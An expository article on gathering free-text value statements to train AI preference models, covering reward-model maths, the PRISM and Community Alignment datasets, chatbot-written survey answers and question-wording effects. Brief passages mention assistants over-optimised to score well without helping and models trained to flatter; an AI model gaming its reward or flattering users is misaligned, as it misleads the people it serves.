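# Collecting value statements from users as free text to train AI preference models

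## What a written value statement is and how a preference model learns

A value statement is a short text, usually a few sentences long, in which a person describes what they value or how they want an AI system to behave. AI developers and researchers collect these statements to train or steer assistants built on large language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage continues. This work is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human preferences or values. Most alignment methods start with people reading two responses to the same request and picking the one they like better. Value statements add people's own descriptions of what they want.

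Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to write a value statement before they rated AI responses. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, quote one participant who wanted an AI that would "be friendly and uplifting in conversation", show them nothing vile or unethical, remember and learn from past conversations, and always be respectful.

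*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The blunt reply tells the user that they will be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm one calls the situation stressful, suggests a single practice run and tells the user to rest afterwards. If this person had sent the message, a developer could guess from their statement that they would prefer the warm reply. If both replies were warm and one was three times as long, the statement would not help the developer guess which one they would prefer.

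### How choices become scores

A preference model, also called a reward model, predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. It learns from pairwise comparisons, each of which consists of a request, two responses and a record of which one someone chose. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a last layer that turns the model's internal representation of the request and the response into a single number, the response's score r.

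To get from scores to choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, writes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as exp(r(A)) divided by the sum of exp(r(A)) and exp(r(B)). Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the more common form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

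If the warm reply scores 1.5 and the blunt one 1.0, the difference is 0.5, and the model predicts that a person will pick the warm reply with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 101.5 and 101.0 would also give 62%, because only the difference enters the formula. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same request.

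For each recorded choice, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person chose. If the person picked the warm reply, the loss is −ln(0.62), or about 0.48. If they picked the blunt one, it is −ln(0.38), or about 0.97. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters so that the chosen response scores higher relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the chosen response a lower probability. A single comparison changes the model very little, but over many thousands it learns to give high scores to responses with the features people tend to choose. It can then score responses that no person has rated.

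Nothing in the formula identifies the person who chose. A pooled model is a preference model that learns from everyone's comparisons together, with no information about individuals. Suppose 100 people compare the two replies and 62 choose the warm one. The score difference that best fits their choices is about 0.5, whether all 100 people were nearly indifferent or 62 strongly disliked the blunt reply and 38 strongly disliked the warm one. In the second case, the pooled model predicts any particular person's choices poorly. A few sentences from that person might improve the predictions a good deal, provided the developer gives the model the text as extra input.

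### How scores train an assistant

Developers usually use a preference model to train another model. Lambert divides the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect comparisons and fit a preference model to them. In the last step, the assistant writes responses, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the assistant from drifting far from the model they started with, because the score only approximates what people want. An assistant optimised strongly enough for the score will produce responses that score well but don't help anyone.

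Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate scoring model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r with a measure of how much more likely the assistant is to produce a response than the starting model was. Each comparison then directly raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that DPO still needs a dataset of preferences. Anything missing from the comparisons is therefore also missing from what DPO learns.

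RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish a model. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In his account, the preference stage mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. A wish for a friendly and uplifting assistant belongs to this stage because no program can check whether a reply is uplifting.

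### What a comparison does not record

Bell and colleagues take an example from HelpSteer2, a public set of human judgments of AI responses. A user writes, using nonsense words, that they have "a flurk in my glooben". One response apologises for not speaking that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer response names the two words it cannot interpret and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the longer response and explained that the request for English came across as snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, someone might conclude that the annotator likes detail, and a preference model could learn to reward length. Several reasons can explain the same choice, and a model would score the next pair differently depending on which reason it learned.

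The strength of the preference is also lost when the record holds only a winner and a loser. People can express strength in words, and some write that an AI should put accuracy above all else, but ratings can also capture it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had participants rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. A developer can turn such ratings into rankings, but not the reverse. Others ask raters how much better the chosen response is and train the preference model to leave a wider gap between the scores when the answer is "much". If strength were the only thing missing, a better rating scale would probably be enough.

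Exceptions are harder to capture without language. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the PRISM statements and found many conditional wishes. One person wrote that the AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". To learn that rule from choices, a developer would need comparisons from this person both with and without such a request, and would have to know in advance that the request mattered. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that a comparison cannot separate what a person likes for themselves from what they think is good for the public. It also doesn't let people raise a wish that neither response touches. For example, no pair of replies to an opening message would reveal that someone wants an assistant that remembers past conversations.

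Bell and colleagues also argue that ordinary comparisons seldom give people occasion to reject vile content, however much they care about avoiding it, because current assistants rarely produce it in ordinary use. When the researchers compared the reasons in HelpSteer2 with the general statements in PRISM, the HelpSteer2 reasons focused on direct and correct answers, while tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in PRISM. This contrast fits their argument but cannot prove it, because different people wrote the two sets of texts, in answer to different questions and about different material.

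A general statement also covers cases for which nobody has compared responses. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) warn that a model trained on examples of safe replies to Holocaust denial will not necessarily respond safely to someone who denies that vaccines work. A person can cover both cases in one sentence about false claims, though a model may not apply it correctly.

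The field built itself on choices because people often cannot describe what they want but recognise it when they see it. Kirk, Bean and colleagues give this as a motive for collecting ratings, and Lambert likewise traces RLHF to preferences that people find hard to put into words. Text can also be ambiguous. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who asks an AI instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. Handing over the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps them learn, and explaining the concepts does a bit of both. The word "helpful" does not decide between these, whereas a choice between two actual replies would. Collecting both text and choices makes sense because each is strong roughly where the other is weak.

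### Values, preferences and instructions

Researchers use the words "value" and "preference" loosely. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. The first figure is rough because the annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values.

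A preference ranks options, such as a warm reply over a blunt one. An instruction tells the assistant what to do, such as to remember earlier conversations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes instructions from intentions, preferences, interests and values. He illustrates the danger of taking instructions literally with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted exactly as he stated it.

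*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values narrowly enough to be useful, as criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental", meaning not held only as a means to something else. Respect would probably qualify for the writer of the opening statement. A preference for short answers might not, if the person has it only because they read on a small phone.

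The distinction matters in practice because an instruction can stop making sense in a new situation while the value behind it still applies. But people who write value statements do not sort their wishes this way. The opening example mixes a value (respect), a stylistic preference (an uplifting tone) and a feature request (memory) in four short sentences. The term "value statement" therefore covers all three, and whoever uses the text has to tell them apart.

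### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a person says they want, while a revealed preference is what their choices or ratings show they favour. The term "revealed preference" comes from economics, where it carries assumptions about how choices reflect preferences, so Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues call their participants' ratings "contextual preferences" instead. AI researchers now commonly use the term more loosely, treating every pairwise comparison as evidence of revealed preference and every value statement as a stated preference.

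*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) draws on older research on judgment to give several reasons why the two can disagree. People may lack insight into their own choices. In psychological experiments, the importance people say they give a piece of information only partly matches its weight in their actual judgments, and people will even explain choices they did not make. The statement and the measurement may also be about different things. Someone who asks for "informative" answers is naming an impression that readers form from cues such as length and formatting, and a researcher who counts words may miss that impression altogether. Or the preference may change with the request, so that no single summary fits. Better questions could help with the last two problems, but they would help much less when people do not know what drives their choices.

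When a person's value statement conflicts with their choices or ratings, the statement is not necessarily wrong. Edelman and colleagues observe that a person who puts career before relationships makes the same visible choice whether ambition or social pressure drives it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly notes that clicks may not benefit the person who clicks or reflect their values. Ratings of AI responses can also be distorted. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred responses that agreed with them and judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. If someone asks for honest disagreement but rewards flattery, a developer who trains only on the ratings trains the model to flatter, perhaps without noticing.

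### From question to test

A value statement begins with an elicitation prompt, the question and instructions that the person responds to. The answer may need a follow-up. For example, "always be respectful" doesn't make clear whether the model may tell someone that their draft is bad. The developer then has to convert the text into a training signal. They can feed it to the preference model directly, or have another language model, an AI labeller, read it and decide which of two responses fits it better. They can also break the statement into criteria, each a requirement that a response can meet or fail. The conversion can omit some of the person's wishes. Bell and colleagues had a language model split the opening statement into separate principles, and the three in their printed example cover friendliness, unethical content and memory, but not the closing request for respect.

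Researchers can test a value statement by holding back some of the person's choices and predicting them with and without the statement. Suppose the pooled model gives the warm reply a 62% chance and the statement raises this to 80%. If the person chooses the warm reply, the log loss falls from 0.48 to 0.22. If they choose the blunt one, it rises from 0.97 to 1.61. A statement that makes the model more confident therefore improves its predictions only if the person makes the predicted choice often enough for the reductions in loss to outweigh the increases.

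## How people are asked for their values and what they write

To test a value statement against someone's choices, a researcher needs both from the same person. Which choices the statement applies to depends on what the researcher asked for. A general instruction to an AI applies to everything the person rates later. So does a self-description, but the reader has to infer what such a person would want from an AI. A reason given after choosing a response applies only to that choice. Companies also collect instructions that users type into an assistant's settings, which apply to every later conversation. Other projects have a crowd write criteria for judging answers to particular requests, as in the CoVal dataset, or have an AI interview people about their values.

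### The PRISM survey

Much of the later research on value statements relies on PRISM, which contains an instruction, a self-description and written feedback from the same people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected the data between 22 November and 22 December 2023. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

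The researchers ordered a sample of 300 people for the United Kingdom and another of 300 for the United States. Prolific matched both to a simplified census by age, ethnicity and gender. Two cyberattacks interrupted some participants, and Prolific filled their places before they came back, so the samples grew to 386 and 341 people and only roughly matched the census. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that Prolific's many European and North American workers would not crowd out everyone else. The participants are more varied than those in most collections of human feedback, but 969 of the 1,500 are White, 886 are native English speakers and almost three in five have a university degree.

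Participants filled in a survey before they talked to any model. One question asked them to imagine they were instructing an AI language model, and to think of their answer as core principles that the AI would try to follow whatever the task. They were to describe "what characteristics, personality traits or features you believe the AI should consistently exhibit". They could also name behaviour or content they didn't want to see, and explain how the AI should adapt to different contexts, such as professional help and storytelling. The question asked for two to five sentences in their own words.

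Another question, with the same limit, asks people to describe their values, core beliefs or guiding principles in life, with examples such as values they would teach their children or qualities they look for in friends. People use different words in answering the two questions. The most frequent adjective in the instructions is "factual", with 221 uses, followed by "accurate". In the self-descriptions it is "good", followed by "hard", often as part of "hard work". A developer can check more or less directly whether a response meets a request for factual answers, but a belief in hard work is much less useful for judging a response. It might mean the person wants an assistant that makes them solve the problem themselves, or one that does the dull parts so they can get more done.

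Most participants wrote a few dozen words:

| Text in PRISM | Number of texts | Median length (words) | Middle half (words) | Longest (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to an AI | 1,500 | 40 | 26–57 | 1,655 |
| Self-description | 1,500 | 40 | 28–56 | 278 |
| Feedback on a conversation | 8,011 | 25 | 16–37 | 283 |

The survey also asked participants to rate eight statements, such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses", by moving a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree". The software stored the position as a number from 0 to 100 but did not show it. The statements cover helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity, personalisation and whether the AI reflects the person's own values. Helpfulness and factuality both averaged about 89, and fluency 87. When nearly everyone wants an attribute,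 knowing that one person wants it does little to predict how their choices will differ from other people's. Answers about reflecting the person's own values varied far more, around an average of 54. Chen and colleagues counted 37 participants who gave identical ratings to all seven of the attributes that PRISM asks about again after each conversation, so those ratings do not show which of the seven matter most to them.

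### The conversations and the feedback

After the survey, the researchers asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two about anything they liked, two about something that was important to them or represented their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. The participant wrote an opening message, and up to four models from a pool of 21 replied. The participant rated the replies, and the highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two replies at each later turn. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

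At the end of each conversation, participants used sliders to record how well the reply they had rated highest in the opening turn did on the seven attributes, and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. They then wrote feedback on the whole conversation, including what was good, bad or missing and what an ideal exchange would have looked like. One participant wrote that "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth". Someone could ask for this in a general instruction, but may only think of it after a model hasn't asked them any questions.

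A pseudonymous identifier links each person's survey to their ratings and feedback. Of the 1,500 participants, 104 completed the survey but no conversations, so they have no ratings or feedback to link. The other 1,396 took the survey first, so they could not have written their instructions to justify ratings they had already given. Writing the instructions could still have influenced their ratings, since a person who has just written that accuracy matters most may rate with that in mind.

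The models never received the participants' instructions. Someone who asked for short, friendly answers got the same models as everyone else, so they couldn't find out whether they would dislike the answers their instruction produced.

### Reasons attached to single choices

Feedback on a whole conversation can cover several choices, so it may be unclear which one a complaint refers to. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that ties written feedback more closely to a particular choice. The team, mostly at Meta, hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At each turn of a conversation, an annotator picked the best of four responses. The dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons, and annotators explained their choice in writing for about 103,000 of them (44%). One annotator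 praised a response for "its measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace".

Zhang, Milli and colleagues expect these explanations to be easier to use in training than PRISM's feedback, because each one belongs to a particular set of responses. But people mostly explain a choice by discussing the responses they were shown, so their reasons can only be as varied as those responses. In the researchers' example, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if all four replies are secular, the explanation may not mention religion.

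To find out how often this happens, the team had 21 models answer everyday requests and used another model to classify the replies. The classification used two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, versus self-expression. When a model answered the same request four times independently, as in ordinary sampling, only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply and 30% included one that favoured survival values. When the researchers instead asked a model to write all four replies together and make them represent diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%. Community Alignment uses this second method for most of its candidate responses, so its annotators chose between replies with more varied values.

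A religious person who writes a general instruction can ask the AI to respect their faith without seeing any of its replies. But they have to think of this unprompted, and many people will leave something out when they have two to five sentences to cover everything an AI might do.

Community Alignment also has more data on each person than PRISM. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn one person's preferences and to hold back some of their choices for testing. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They went through training and attention tests, and people audited their written explanations. These checks probably remove careless answers, but they cannot establish that the stated reason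 drove the choice.

### Instructions typed into an assistant's settings

Outside research, most people who write down what they want from an AI probably do so in a product. ChatGPT limits custom instructions to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*. Even the lower limit is almost six times the average length of PRISM's instructions, which is 260 characters. In Claude, users answer the question "What preferences should Claude consider in responses?" Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features* gives preferred methods, terms they often use and typical situations they face as examples. These examples prompt people to describe their working habits more than their moral values.

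The incentives also differ from those of a paid survey. A user who writes a careless custom instruction gets worse answers until they fix it, whereas a PRISM participant was paid the same however carefully they wrote. Users can revise an instruction if they dislike the results, so one that has stayed in place for months has been tested in use, unlike a survey answer. But these texts come only from people who opened the settings, and someone who asks for British spelling and metric units may have left out values they consider too obvious to mention.

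People seem to like being asked. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study. They viewed personalisation that asks for their preferences more favourably than personalisation that infers them from demographics, chat history or a psychological profile. However, they had twice signed up for paid studies about their preferences, so they may be keener on such questions than most users.

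Both companies' policies allow them to train on what users write in these settings, with conditions. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). When OpenAI launched custom instructions, it wrote that it takes steps to remove personal identifiers from the instructions before using them to improve its models. It does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

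Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* includes "custom styles or conversation preferences" in the chat data that the company may use to improve its models. It excludes incognito chats, even for users who have turned on the setting that permits training. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*, the company separates chats from the user's ID before using them, where the user has given permission.

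Permission to train on this text doesn't show that either company trains a preference model on it. To train one, a developer would have to keep the instruction together with the person's reactions to responses. Anthropic's list covers the whole related conversation along with the preferences, so the instruction and reactions could stay together within one chat. Testing a person's value statement requires connecting their choices across many chats, which would be harder without the user ID.

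### Time and effort

Every PRISM participant answered both written questions in the survey, and no two people submitted the same text. The shortest instruction has two words and the shortest self-description has one. The 8,011 pieces of feedback include 7,953 different texts. The feedback box carried the warning "Do not copy and paste". A participant could still have copied something from a website, and it would count as a different text if nobody else submitted the same passage.

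People seem to have answered quickly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale put the median time for the whole survey at 13 minutes. With about 20 questions, that is about 39 seconds each, although people presumably spent longer on the two that required writing. The mean is 36 minutes because the timer kept running when participants left and returned later, in one case after about six days. PRISM's published times cover only the survey as a whole, so they don't show how long anyone spent on the instruction.

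Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded the answers by theme and treat them as "top of mind" preferences, which depend partly on what a person has recently read or experienced. One participant in ten was not at all familiar with language models when writing instructions for one, so their answers may reflect what they had heard about AI more than what they had found useful or annoying when using it.

### Answers that a language model wrote

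Participants can also have a chatbot write their answers. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tried to prevent this by appealing to participants' honesty, explaining that the research depended on their own words and warning that machine-written answers would earn no payment. They did not use software to block chatbot use. Afterwards they drew 25 texts at random from each of four groups: instructions, self-descriptions, opening messages and feedback. One researcher read all 100 and judged that people had written every one. The team also ran the 46 longest texts through a detection program, and a second researcher checked the 11 that the program had not clearly identified as human-written.

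It is reassuring that the readers found no machine-written text among the 25 instructions, but the sample is small. Even if they could recognise every machine-written text, the true share could be as high as about 11%, at the 95% confidence level.

Newer estimates for Prolific fall just below that figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports on 928 people who took part in three studies between May and July 2025. The researchers recorded keystrokes and looked for participants who had pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than their answers required. About 9% submitted answers they apparently hadn't typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, who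 pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of the Prolific participants who took the standard survey and 84% of participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks.

Those percentages include people who wrote an answer and had a chatbot tidy it up, because the finished text looks the same as an answer the chatbot wrote from scratch. The difference matters for value statements because a participant who writes English as a second language might express their wishes more exactly with help, whereas a chatbot that answers from scratch has no access to those wishes.

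Some published figures are much higher or lower because they measure something else. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants had used language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers asked around 800 Prolific users about their survey work in general. Someone who used a model once counts towards the 34% but would usually go undetected in any single study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. That study was mainly designed to detect surveys that chatbots had completed on their own, which may explain much of the gap. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected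 that outside researchers cannot check the tool.

The best-supported estimate of chatbot use in a careful study on Prolific in mid-2025 is a little under 10%. This estimate comes from surveys on other subjects, such as drones, and more people may use a chatbot when asked to write several sentences about their values.

Machine-written answers can easily pass for good ones. In Xu and Malkin's survey, answers flagged as machine-written to a question about handling personal data had a median of 31 words and four themes, against 12 words and one theme for the rest. They were also more similar to one another in meaning. Some of this could reflect the platform, since 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk. But Zhang, Xu and Alvero also found that generated text was more uniform, and more positive in tone, than answers people had written before ChatGPT existed. A developer who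 keeps only long and detailed value statements would therefore tend to keep the machine-written ones. If the participants then rated responses themselves, the training data would pair their real choices with a generic list of virtues, and the preference model would learn to give honest value statements too little weight.

Attempts to stop participants from using AI to write their answers have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none for using it, compared with 4 of 50 without the request, a difference that could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants still appeared to use a language model, and 29.4% gave useless replies such as "yes" to questions that called for an explanation.

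Researchers often look for the wrong signs that an answer is machine-written. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed machine-written answers, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin flagged were, if anything, slower, taking a median of about ten minutes against six for the others. Asking people directly also failed on Prolific, where all 150 participants denied using AI, including the five the researchers had flagged.

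Keystroke records work better for now because most people who use a chatbot still paste its answer. They would be less useful against software that fills in the whole survey and imitates typing. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) mixed human answers to three real surveys with answers they generated with AI in several ways. Existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI, but did little better than guessing when an AI agent played a consistent person throughout the survey. A method that combined traces of how the agents behaved across the survey beat the best existing detector by 0.14 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Someone who knows which traces the researchers look for can instruct the agent to avoid them one by one.

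## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Even when people answer in their own words, the wording of the question can change which wishes they express. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, treat a survey as a kind of conversation. Respondents work out what the question means, search their memory, form a judgement and report it. Throughout, they assume that everything the researcher shows them is relevant, and they try to supply what the researcher needs and does not already know. The wording therefore affects which ideas come to mind first and what people think the researcher wants, and it can also affect how much effort they are willing to make.

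Most experiments on these effects concern jobs, food, politics or student life. The general pattern probably carries over to AI, since people search their memory and guess at the questioner's intentions whatever the subject, but the effects may differ in size. Most people know what they want from a job, whereas many have never considered how a language model should behave, and people with less settled views may depend more on the wording.

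### An open question or a list

In an experiment published in 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some chose from a card with five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. Others answered in their own words. Nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside the five options, according to *Wiki surveys*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*.

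A list can also produce answers that hardly anyone would volunteer. Schuman and Presser asked what children most need to prepare them for life. When respondents chose from a list, 61.5% picked "To think for themselves", but only 4.6% gave an answer of that kind when there was no list.

Schwarz and Hippler attribute such gaps partly to memory, because recognising an idea is easier than recalling it. People also leave out what seems self-evident, and they may be unsure whether a thought is the kind the researcher wants. A list removes these obstacles only for the options on it. People rarely use an "other" box, so wishes that the researcher did not foresee tend to go unrecorded.

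PRISM contains both kinds of question. Participants used sliders to rate the importance of factual and informative responses, and the average was about 89 out of 100. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that truthfulness was the most common request in the written instructions, appearing in 49% of them. Even if everyone who wrote about truthfulness had moved the slider to 100, the rest would have averaged about 78. A developer who assumed that people who didn't mention accuracy don't care about it would therefore misread many of them. This comparison is not an experiment, and participants could rate accuracy highly without giving anything up, so the ratings probably overstate how much they would sacrifice for it.

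People may also keep quiet about wishes that embarrass them. *Asking Survey Respondents about Reasons* (2014) reports an experiment in which interviewers asked 608 entrepreneurs in Ethiopia why they did not advertise, share storage or switch suppliers. Those who heard a list of possible reasons gave more reasons than those who answered freely, and more of their reasons were socially undesirable. Someone who enjoys flattery from an assistant might likewise tick that option on a list but never write it down. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI.

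*Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found experimentally that, on balance, open answers reflect the concerns that matter to people. VoxEU's *Open-ended survey questions elicit people's first-order concerns* adds that an answer may be a gut reaction or a considered view, and recommends checking open answers against closed ones. CoVal combines both formats by having people rate pre-written criteria and letting them write their own.

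Developers who collect ratings along with free text have to word the rating questions carefully too. Schwarz and Hippler describe a survey in which German adults rated their success in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the six lowest points. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% did. People took 0 to mean an absence of success and −5 to mean failure. PRISM's software hid the numbers behind its sliders, so they couldn't influence users in this way.

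### An abstract question or a concrete case

PRISM asked for principles that an AI should follow whatever the task. A researcher can instead describe a situation and ask what the AI should do in it. *Botender* (2025), which is about communities that design AI agents together, draws on earlier research in which concrete cases made abstract policies easier to discuss. It also draws on the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people state a principle, judge particular cases, and revise either the principle or the judgement until the two agree. The most useful cases are those where the principle and the judgement conflict. For example, someone who writes that an AI should always be honest might hesitate over a seven-year-old who asks whether their drawing is good, which would show that the principle needs an exception.

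The best AI-specific evidence on this choice comes from Bell and colleagues, who compared general statements in PRISM with reasons for particular choices in HelpSteer2. They counted the texts that contained at least one keyword for each theme. Tone words appeared in 25.5% of the general statements and 3.6% of the reasons, fairness words in 11.5% and 0.7%, and safety words in 10.7% and 2.5%. Directness words were more common in the reasons (14.2%) than in the general statements (8.3%). The two groups differed in more than how abstract the question was, and PRISM's wording may account for part of the gap. It asks about "personality traits" and about content that people do not want to see, which invites remarks on tone and safety.

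Before Germany's 2013 federal election, interviewers for the German Longitudinal Election Study asked people who did not plan to vote for their most important reason. After the election, they asked a different sample of non-voters almost the same question. The share who mentioned circumstances such as illness or lack of time rose from 10% to 26.5%, while the share who complained that parties and politicians were selfish fell from 30.4% to 10.5%. People seem to think of more practical details when explaining a real occasion than a general plan. But some people in the second sample had presumably meant to vote and then fallen ill, which would by itself raise the share who mentioned circumstances.

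A researcher also has to decide whether to have people judge one principle at a time or compare several. Bell and colleagues randomly assigned 101 people to one of two surveys about two lists of AI principles. They had derived the first list from people's choices alone, and the second from written reasons and general value statements. Of the 51 people who saw both whole lists, 41 preferred the second for themselves and 10 the first. The other 50 people rated single principles from both lists on a five-point scale. For personal use, principles from the first list averaged 4.57 and those from the second 4.44, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly every principle sounds good alone, so separate ratings do little to show which ones people prefer. A value statement that names five good qualities has the same weakness, because its writer didn't have to rank them.

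A small student project that compared the two formats gave contradictory results. Kastelein and four fellow students built models of people's health-related values from their answers, then let them correct the models (*Evaluating the Accuracy of User Values Elicited through a Textual Interface*, 2023). In a chatbot, people changed an average of 5.07 values after answering about each value separately and 0.80 after comparing values. In a graphical interface, they changed 1.30 after separate questions and 5.33 after comparisons. Each version had only 15 participants, four of whom were among the researchers, so the results do not favour either format.

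### Examples in the question

Researchers add examples to a question to show what kind of answer they want, but people may simply repeat the examples. *Examples in Open-Ended Survey Questions* calls this the focusing hypothesis.

Experiments on food and health care suggest that the effect of an example depends on whether people would have thought of it anyway. In *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions*, people reported eating more when the examples were commonly eaten foods than when they were rarely eaten ones. Atypical examples changed the answers more than typical ones, probably because typical foods come to mind without help. *Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires* reports a field experiment with 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Examples helped people recall kinds of events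 that do not readily come to mind. Giving more obvious examples may reduce recall, because reading part of a set makes it harder to think of the rest.

If value statements work the same way, offering "accurate" as an example would gain little, since about half of people already mention accuracy in some form. An example such as "whether it should ask you questions" would probably draw many more answers on that subject, but it would be hard to tell whether they were genuine. Researchers can in principle check whether an example improved a report about food, because people either ate the food or did not. There is no such fact to check a wish about AI against, and a person reminded of a real wish writes the same text as a person who took the wish from the question. The evidence is also narrow because it comes mainly from English questionnaires in the United States (Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald,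 2022, *The Devil Is in the Details*).

PRISM's question gives "professional assistance vs. storytelling" as an example of the contexts an AI might adapt to. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often asked for different behaviour in professional settings than in casual or storytelling ones, and noted that the question had mentioned this. Some participants may have already held this view, some may have adopted it on the spot, and others may have repeated it because they thought it was part of the task. Every participant read the same wording, so researchers cannot tell from the dataset how large each group is.

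Other parts of the question may have had similar effects. Participants were told that the AI would "always try to follow" their principles, and many wrote "always" or "every time" in their answers. When asked about their own values, they were told they might think of values they would teach their children, and "hard work", the kind of value parents teach, recurs in the answers. These are only inferences from a resemblance between question and answer.

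A developer can still use answers that repeat the example, but should give more weight to what people add to it. "Formal for work, creative for stories" adds little to the question. If someone writes that stories may include swearing but work emails may not, they have added a detail of their own. A researcher could measure the example's effect directly by randomly assigning people to see no example, PRISM's example or a different contrast, such as medical advice versus jokes, and then counting how often each contrast appears in each group's answers.

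Some researchers leave out examples. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked people to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose between lotteries for them. They gave no sample instructions in order to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. Participants had just made 13 such choices themselves and could look at them while writing. Even so, 6 of the 296 people who finished wrote nothing informative, including one who wrote only "select A". All participants received the same directions, without examples, so the study cannot show whether leaving out examples improved the other responses.

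### One imagined respondent and three questions

This example uses an invented respondent and invented answers. Ana is an accountant who writes short stories at weekends. She wants correct figures and formal emails at work. When she shows an AI a story, she wants frank criticism but wants to do the rewriting herself.

Suppose a researcher asks her how an AI should behave. Ana writes, "It should be accurate and polite, and it shouldn't make things up."

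A second version of the question adds that she can describe different contexts, such as professional help and storytelling. This time she writes, "It should be accurate and polite. At work it should be formal, but with stories it can be more creative."

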